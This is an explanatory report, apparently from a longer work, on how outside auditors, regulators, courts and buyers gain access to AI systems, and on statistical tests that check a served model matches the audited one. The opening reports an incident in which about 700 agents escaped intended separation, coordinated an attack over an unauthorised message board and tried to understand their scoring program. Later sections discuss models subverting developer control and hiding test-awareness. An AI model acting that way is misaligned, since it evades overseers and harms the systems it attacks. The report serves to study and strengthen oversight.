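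According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only outside investigation of the breach. The three researchers had six days in OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI agreed to further visits after early drafts exposed gaps. The researchers used those visits to ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing. They also requested a fuller set of transcripts. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and that the volume of material forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

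InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. The investigators also found that one of the agents' main motives was to understand the program that was scoring their work.

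Transcripts are good evidence of what the agents wrote to one another and in what order, but weaker evidence of why they acted as they did. The investigators could read a stated motive, but they couldn't rerun the model with a different scoring program to see whether it still attacked. Without the infrastructure data, they also had little way to check the transcripts against what had happened on the machines, or to confirm that they had all the relevant transcripts. The report was about the agents' conduct, so it isn't a verdict on OpenAI's security as a whole.

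The incident strengthened the case for giving auditors access earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the breach arose long before OpenAI had a finished model to release, so outsiders who test only finished models could not have caught it.

### The September promises

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same promise. The obvious danger was that each company would decide for itself what the phrase meant. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

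1. Auditors keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Auditors can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company gets a limited time to redact, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
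4. The company doesn't retaliate over unwelcome findings, and the auditors' funding is secure enough to survive them.
5. Access matches that of the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September, made a vaguer commitment to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes the accord as calling on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess whether the controls work, with an independent board committee overseeing the findings and the response. But the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to assess the controls, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI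 assurance and would presumably gain from stricter definitions. Even so, Desai's prediction that companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits looks right, judging by the next two months.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements covering four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

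| Arrangement | What the auditor can inspect | Scope | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, ongoing | Internal tools and non-public data, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Broad: safety practices, incidents, and how models are trained | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, including unreleased and partly trained ones; training data; monitoring records; some staff | Four agreed claims | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
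| METR at OpenAI | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | METR sets its own priorities within that run | OpenAI can redact confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning; selected alignment tests; past transcripts; safety documents | Agreed in advance; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
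| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models | Monitoring and debugging training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Its principles for outside assessors had already included time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is reasonable for a security hole, which an attacker could exploit as soon as the report came out. It would be harder to justify for the loan assistant, because customers would keep getting bad recommendations during the delay.

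Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest financial terms. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI also supplies Apollo with computing power and tools. Anthropic gives METR's six staff members equipment and workspace. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

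Access to employees has caused the most argument. Apollo's team can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. They can publish what they learn in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or a log that showed it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

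In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read its internal Slack messages. Interviews with staff "help you find your blind spots," Von Arx said. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Safety discussions on Slack are mixed with personal messages and business strategy, which is a reason to restrict some channels but not to keep auditors out of the ones about safety.

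Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI instead presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which is plausible because the accord defines so little.

### What readers got from METR's access

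Anthropic's written terms are better, and METR has published work under them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

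METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out the same day on the same redaction terms. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The right to redact didn't stop METR from disagreeing publicly about Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which it thought the models might already have crossed.

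Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. The METR team with much deeper access saw far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Deeper access may therefore produce a better-informed conclusion that outsiders are less able to check.

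### Apollo's four claims

Apollo has organised its work at OpenAI around four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The claims support one another. The third depends heavily on the fourth, because a lack of flagged subversion attempts is reassuring only if OpenAI's monitors would have flagged a real one. Checking the first claim requires access to partly trained models, because evidence can appear during training and later become hidden. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 model in which signs that the model knew it was being tested rose from 2% to more than 20% over one stage of training. They also warn that a model can learn to stop stating such reasoning, in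 which case a test of the finished version might find nothing.

For the loan assistant, the equivalents might be that the training examples didn't favour the bank's loans, that difficult test questions don't bring out favouritism, that last month's real conversations contain none, and that the bank's own checks would have caught any favouritism.

OpenAI says that Apollo will get "selected" models and partly trained versions. As with the bank's prompts for March, finding no problems in a selection can't support a claim about all of OpenAI's models. Apollo's right to explain its conditions and limitations is therefore important, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes it as an essential part of the deal.

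### Whether embedded auditors stay independent

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR on those grounds. Gyges also objects that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

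Charnock and colleagues suggest standard remedies for divided loyalties: rotating auditors, having colleagues who don't work at the company review the findings, and imposing a waiting period before an auditor can take a job there or at a competitor. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners have to wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Each remedy has drawbacks. A newly rotated auditor has to learn the company's systems from scratch, and few people have the expertise to begin with.

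METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, though fairly mildly, which is some evidence that its judgement stayed independent after it moved into Anthropic's offices. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a company can still end a voluntary arrangement even with rotation or a waiting period. Only a law or a regulator could reliably prevent that.

Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, and thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. This commercial relationship would make Goodfire's findings weaker evidence for an outsider deciding whether to trust OpenAI, though they may still be useful to OpenAI's engineers, who are their main audience.

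Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Almost nobody else can repeat an audit that relied on access granted only to the auditor.

### Terms to settle before starting

Most of these disputes concern points that the parties could have written down at the start. The table lists the main points, with terms that an auditor of the loan assistant might reasonably propose.

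| Question to settle | Possible terms for the loan assistant |
|---|---|
| What can the auditor see? | Every prompt version, the index, the retrieval logs and the fine-tuning data, each listed by name |
| Who decides on requests for more? | The bank, within five working days, giving written reasons for any refusal |
| Can the auditor run the system as well as read its records? | Yes, on a separate copy, changing one component at a time |
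| What about suppliers? | The bank obtains the cloud company's and the contractor's consent before work starts |
| Whom can the auditor interview? | Anyone who worked on the assistant, without a manager present |
| Who controls the notes? | The auditor, who keeps them on a bank laptop; the bank checks only for customers' data |
| When does the work end? | After six weeks, with an extension if the bank delivers records late |
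| What can the bank redact or delay? | Customers' data, security details and named trade secrets, within 14 days; no delay beyond 30 days |
| Who pays? | The bank pays a fixed fee in advance, whatever the findings |
| What protects the auditor? | The bank won't sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope, and whistleblowing rights stay intact |
| Who settles disputes? | A board committee, which also receives the unredacted report |
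| What if the bank pulls out? | The auditor can still publish the audit's purpose, its dates and the fact that the bank ended it |

The bank may not accept all of this. The term most worth insisting on is probably the right to publish what the bank refused and whether its redactions affected the conclusions. Transluce, Apollo and METR all secured some version of this right. It lets an auditor with poor access at least warn readers how little the audit covered. Without it, even an auditor with excellent access may end up lending credibility to a misleading report.

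## Access compelled by regulators, courts and buyers

A company can withdraw from a voluntary audit, but not from one that a law, court order or contract requires. A compulsory audit gives the auditor less freedom, however. A regulator can demand only what its statute lists, a litigant can demand only what bears on the lawsuit, and both may have to keep most of their findings secret. The invented bank lends in pounds, but suppose it also has customers in Ireland and that EU law covers that part of its business.

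### What a model's developer has to write down

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as the one underneath the loan assistant, separately from the systems that companies build from them. Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Under Annex XI to the Act, the documentation must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, the reasons for the main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for, and how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also describe their test results and, where applicable, their fine-tuning and how the software components fit together.

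All of this is the developer's own account. If the developer documents a filter for removing advertising from the training data, a regulator learns that the filter existed and can ask to see it, but doesn't yet know whether it worked.

The public gets much less: a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary has to list the large public datasets the developer used and the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped (for smaller companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower). It must also disclose whether the developer trained on people's interactions with its products. The Commission asks for less detail about some sources to protect trade secrets. A newspaper could therefore learn that a developer scraped its website, but probably not which articles the developer took.

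The consumer group would learn almost nothing about the loan assistant from the summary. A firm that modifies someone else's model must publish a summary only if the change is large enough to make the firm the provider of a new general-purpose model, and training on some loan conversations is very unlikely to qualify.

Early compliance was poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer, in what it describes as an exhaustive search. The duty had applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce it until 2 August 2026, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. The maximum fine is now 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

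### How far the AI Office can look inside a model

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

The access available for such an evaluation is deeper than anything the auditors at OpenAI and Anthropic have announced. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August 2026, the Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, every level of access that employees have, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while the model runs. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators looked at, whereas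 a company hosting a voluntary audit can usually log everything.

The regulation also tells the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. METR's and Apollo's agreements with OpenAI could therefore count against them, though such a contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert. The Commission may have to choose between experts who already know how these companies work and experts with no ties to them.

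Articles 91 and 92 apply to the model and its provider. An evaluation could show whether the base model's outputs favor certain lenders, but it would not cover the bank's system prompt or index.

### What the AI Office has done so far

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to give it access voluntarily. In May, KFGO reported a Commission spokesman as saying that OpenAI was proactively offering access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached the point of discussing it.

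The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

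The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems, including the Hugging Face breach. It had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market.

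By November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter summarises an open letter urging the EU to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines, and to build the capacity to verify what companies declare. So far the Commission has used its new powers to obtain written answers, and there is no public sign that its evaluators have examined a model's weights.

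### High-risk systems and the wait until December 2027

National authorities have different powers over "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that covers uses such as hiring and credit assessment. Article 74 of the Act gives them full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the system, as far as their tasks require. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and only after checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. For a bank's system, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

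These powers cover some of the loan assistant's components more clearly than others. The fine-tuning examples are plainly training data. The retrieval index is harder to classify because the bank updates it after development. Article 74 doesn't mention weights, and a determined lawyer could argue that they aren't source code. The documentation may help with the system prompt, because Annex IV requires a provider to describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime and to keep dated, signed test reports. These records could settle the claim about March's prompts if the bank counts a prompt edit as a relevant change.

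All this assumes that the loan assistant is high-risk, which it probably isn't. A system that assesses a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that only compares loans doesn't seem to be, even if its comparisons are skewed. The assistant could become high-risk if the bank let it estimate an applicant's chance of approval.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet either. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review). The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). National authorities may need the extra time, since only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points for this work by March 2026, seven months after the deadline (高, 2026,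 *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

The amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor, under the revised Article 75, of most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Financial supervisors still oversee financial institutions' high-risk systems that are directly connected with financial services. A supervisor that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. This would help when a bank's supplier refuses to cooperate.

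For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents. Under the new Article 75a, it can also enter the company's premises, copy records and question staff. The retention power is valuable because prompts and indexes change quickly. But the Office can enter only premises in the EU, and the best-known AI companies do most of their development in California.

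### Platforms' algorithms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, has included similar powers for longer. The Commission can order platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to provide access to their databases and algorithms and to explain them.

Researchers can also apply through a national regulator for non-public data if they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, and are studying a systemic risk such as the spread of illegal content. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. A platform can ask for the request to be narrowed if disclosure would expose trade secrets or create a security vulnerability. This is one of the few access routes that require researchers to publish their results, which must be available free of charge.

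Platforms must also let eligible researchers use data that is already public on their sites. In January 2024, the Commission asked 17 companies how they were doing this, as Reuters reported in *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024).

The Commission's case against the social network X shows how long such investigations can take. It opened proceedings in December 2023. In January 2025 it demanded internal documents about X's recommender system, the software that decides which posts people see, and about recent changes to it. It also ordered X to keep documents on any further changes that year, and asked for access to some of the company's commercial data interfaces. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for faults that were visible from outside: a misleading "verified" badge, a poor advertising archive and obstruction of researchers' access to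 public data. It had still published no decision on the recommender in January 2026, when it widened that investigation to cover X's move to a recommender based on the chatbot Grok.

### Court discovery: The New York Times and OpenAI

In American lawsuits each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training on its articles without permission, and other publishers brought related claims. The plaintiffs needed evidence of what text the models had been trained on and how often ChatGPT reproduced it.

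OpenAI set up two virtual machines on which the publishers' lawyers and experts could search its training datasets. They had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased the results stored on one machine in November 2024. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but without their names and folder structure. The publishers said they could no longer use the files to show where their articles had been used to build the models, and had to redo much of the work. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the publishers had asked for, and denied that any training data was lost. A copy of an article is weak evidence if nobody can tell which dataset it came from, so an auditor working on a company's machine should record file names, locations and checksums (short codes used to check whether a file has changed) and keep that record somewhere else.

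The dispute over chat logs lasted longer. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers wanted a sample of 120 million conversations but settled for the 20 million OpenAI offered. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself for agreed terms and hand over only the matches, arguing that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Wang instead ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

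The judges reasoned that conversations that don't reproduce any articles are still relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. The full sample is also useful statistically, because nobody can calculate a rate from the matches alone. If one conversation in 100,000 reproduced an article (an invented rate), the full sample would contain about 200 such conversations, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 14%. The logs also contain what ordinary users typed, which matters because OpenAI had accused the Times of using contrived prompts to make ChatGPT repeat its articles.

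The publishers' lawyers and experts can use the logs only under a protective order, so the public will learn only what appears in open filings, testimony and judgments, which can still be a lot. In a separate case that authors brought against Anthropic, a June 2025 ruling disclosed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

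### What a buyer can write into the contract

A large customer can ask for information without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The largest such customer is probably the US government. A July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", and the Office of Management and Budget issued contract guidance that December in memorandum M-26-04.

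Under the guidance, an agency should at a minimum obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy, summary documents (model, system or data cards), instructions for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency that needs more can ask how training and post-training (fine-tuning after the initial training) affect factual accuracy, what system-level prompts and content filters the vendor applies, and how the model performed on bias tests. It can also ask what a reseller or other intermediary changed. The executive order tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the breach, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

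People will disagree about what counts as neutral, but buyers can use the disclosures whatever standard they apply. An agency checking for commercial favouritism, for example, could also spot a line such as "mention our own products where suitable". The weakness is that the vendor writes the disclosures itself, and they describe the system at only one moment. The vendor can change a prompt the day after signing the contract, so a careful buyer would also require notice of changes and a right to see earlier versions.

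Unlike the consumer group, the bank is a buyer, so before hiring the contractor it could have insisted on receiving the fine-tuning examples and on the right to show them to an auditor. It has less bargaining power once the assistant is running, and a small firm may have none even before hiring a contractor.

### A welfare model that journalists took apart

Public bodies can also face demands under freedom-of-information laws, which often cover the software they use. From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients a year for their risk of fraud, and investigated some of those with the highest scores. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, working with WIRED, obtained the code and eventually the model file. The city also gave them training data on more than 12,000 people, apparently by accident. The journalists published their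 analysis in 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*.

The journalists had the model on their own computers, so they could change one characteristic of a hypothetical person at a time and see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch each raised it. The 315 inputs included caseworkers' judgements of things such as a person's appearance. The training data came from people the city had already investigated, so any bias in its earlier choice of whom to investigate could carry over into the scores. An AI researcher who reviewed the model for the journalists likened its performance to random guessing.

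Auditing the model from its outputs alone would have been difficult, because a welfare recipient couldn't submit 1,000 invented applications and those who were investigated didn't see their scores. But even the model file couldn't show what officials did with the scores, and the journalists had to interview people to learn what an investigation was like. The city had already suspended the model in 2021, after its own auditors criticised it.

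### How the routes compare

| Route | What it can reach | Speed | Secrecy | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation; then weights, code and hosting infrastructure | First requests within weeks of the powers starting; no known evaluation yet | High: the Commission must protect business secrets | The Commission; the developer publishes the training summary |
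| AI Act, high-risk systems | Documentation and data sets; source code as a last resort | From 2 December 2027 at the earliest | High | The authority, within confidentiality rules |
| Digital Services Act, regulators | Large platforms' algorithms, databases and internal documents | Years, in X's case | High | The Commission |
| Digital Services Act, researchers | Platform data, both public and non-public | Probably months per application | Medium: raw data stays protected | The researchers, who must publish their results |
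| Court discovery | Whatever is relevant, including training data and logs | About two years to get the OpenAI logs ordered | High until evidence reaches open court | The court, and the parties within the protective order |
| Purchase contract | Whatever the vendor agrees to, often prompts and test results | Quickest before signing | Set by the contract | Usually nobody without the vendor's consent |
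| Freedom of information | A public body's code, documents and sometimes its model | Months or years | Low once the body releases the material | Anyone who receives it |

The consumer group can't use most of these against the loan assistant, because the bank is private, its chatbot isn't a giant platform, and the high-risk rules probably don't cover it. A lawsuit looks more promising, because the bank promised customers that it would compare the whole market. In a court with broad discovery, a customer who relied on that promise could demand the dated prompts, retrieval logs and fine-tuning examples, and could ask the judge at the start to order the bank not to delete them.

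## Checking that the system examined is the one in use

However the auditor gets access, the bank will probably supply a copy of the loan assistant, either as files or as a separate installation that the auditor can run. If this copy differs from the live system that customers use, the auditor's report may describe the copy accurately but not the live system.

### How the copy and the live system come to differ

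The live system may have changed since the bank made the copy. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, if changes came at random, a copy made in March would have about a 35% chance of being out of date by September. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI never replied, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details.

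The bank may also run the live model in compressed form to save money. Quantization, the usual method, stores each weight with fewer bits, which takes less memory but changes the answers slightly. The router may send some questions to a cheaper model, perhaps only when the system is busy. The bank's app and website might use different system prompts, or a different temperature, which controls how much the model's choice of words varies. An API, the interface through which other programs use a model, may behave differently from the product built on it.

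Finally, the company may prepare a special version for the test. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how, in April 2025, Meta submitted a model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a public leaderboard. The model briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different model to the public as Llama-4 Maverick. LMArena responded that Meta's reading of its policy hadn't matched what it expected from providers, and changed its rules.

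### Version records and hashes

The auditor can start with the easiest check, which is to record exactly what the bank says is running. The record should include the full model name with its release date, the provider, the versions of the system prompt and the serving software, the date of the index, and the sampling settings. It should also include the time of every test and the account used. A name like "latest" doesn't identify the model because it refers to a different one after each release.

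Asking the assistant what model it is doesn't work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) added a line to the system prompts of three other companies' models describing them as Meta's LLaMA, and the models became much less likely to identify themselves correctly. Even without that line, they correctly answered questions about their size or compression less than 5% of the time.

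Next, the auditor hashes the weights, configuration files, prompts and index in the copy, then watches the bank's engineers do the same on the live servers. A hash is a checksum that changes if even one character of the file does, so matching hashes show that the files are identical. A mismatch may be harmless, since the bank might store the same weights in another format, but somebody has to explain it. Hashes can't show that the live assistant answers from those files and not from others on the same server, so the auditor also has to compare answers.

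### Comparing answers with a model equality test

Even identical models give slightly different answers on different hardware. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same two models, with random sampling switched off, and the outputs never matched exactly. The auditor therefore needs a statistical test.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised one that needs only the text of the answers. Let $P$ be the distribution of answers from the copy and $Q$ the distribution from the live system. The null hypothesis, which the auditor tries to reject, is that the two are the same for every test prompt:

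$$H_0:\; P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It compares how much answers resemble one another within each system with how much they do across the two:

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two of the copy's answers to a prompt, $z$ and $z'$ are two of the live system's answers to the same prompt, and $k$ measures how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If the systems are identical, the three averages are about equal and the MMD is near zero. Suppose pairs of answers from the same system agree in 60% of positions, but pairs from different systems agree in 48% (invented figures). The MMD is then 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.24.

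To test whether 0.24 is larger than chance would produce, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups, recompute the statistic, and repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as 0.24, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, sampled an average of 10 answers per prompt from each system, and limited each answer to 50 tokens. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% across several kinds of compression and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text). Power was much lower for the mildest compression, from 32 to 16 bits per weight.

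They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that didn't match the published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Some endpoints were further from the real Llama than a completely different model would have been. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, as the paper discloses.)

An auditor could do the same with 25 loan questions. A rejection would show only that something differs, and that could be the index or the system prompt rather than the model. To rule those out, the auditor should repeat the test with the same instructions and retrieved passages on both sides, if the bank allows it. A pass wouldn't prove a match, particularly if the live system uses another model only some of the time.

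### When only some questions go to another model

Suppose the loan assistant's router sends 10% of questions (an invented figure) to a cheaper model, and the auditor can always recognise that model's answers. The chance that none of $n$ independent questions is sent to the cheaper model is $0.9^n$, which is about 12% for 20 questions and about 0.5% for 50. If the router diverts only 1% of questions, the auditor needs about 300 to reduce the chance of missing the cheaper model to 5%.

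The real chance of missing the cheaper model is usually higher. An auditor who can recognise only three in ten of its answers will miss it 22% of the time with 50 questions. The questions also have to be independent. If the bank diverts traffic only on busy evenings, the auditor learns no more from 50 questions on a Tuesday morning than from one.

Equality tests are poor at detecting such mixtures. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large model's answers with answers from a compressed version, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that providers' own system prompts can also cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers for substitution.

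*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses both problems. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model to score how surprising each live answer is. A changed setting makes the whole batch of answers more or less surprising, so the method first fits a single temperature to the batch to correct for that shift. It then counts the answers that still exceed the expected surprise by more than three standard deviations, and compares that count with the counts the claimed model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

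On 26 apparently honest endpoints, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When calibrated for the same range of honest configurations, neither model equality testing nor the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected any substitution in the main comparison. However, API-TAIL can miss an older release of the same model. It caught one such substitute only 33% of the time with short answers and never caught another with longer answers, so a bank that left last year's version running on some of its servers might well pass.

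There is evidence that some unofficial resellers substitute other models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to well-known models without documenting how they get it, and 187 research papers that had used them. The researchers checked 24 endpoints from three of the services with fingerprinting, which matches a model's answers to set questions against a library of known models. Eleven failed this check, and three more deviated substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through each reseller.

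Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching a cheaper model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that a drop in accuracy alone doesn't identify the cause. When they tried the methods on endpoints they had set up themselves, fingerprinting missed 5% of substitutions and model equality testing missed about 19%. These resellers are very different from a regulated bank, so their failure rate isn't a good estimate for the loan assistant.

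### Repeating the comparison

A system that passes an equality test in March may have changed by June, but repeating the full test every hour would be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that it would cost $146 a year per endpoint at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $0.14 for their own method. Their method sends the letter "x", requests one token in reply, and compares the average log probabilities of the possible tokens with those from an earlier period. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it had more trouble with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

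The method needs grey-box access to log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned. A provider could also recognise the letter "x" and return a stored copy of the old reply. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need log probabilities. It looks for prompts on which the model is almost undecided between two tokens, because a small change to the model can then change which token it outputs.

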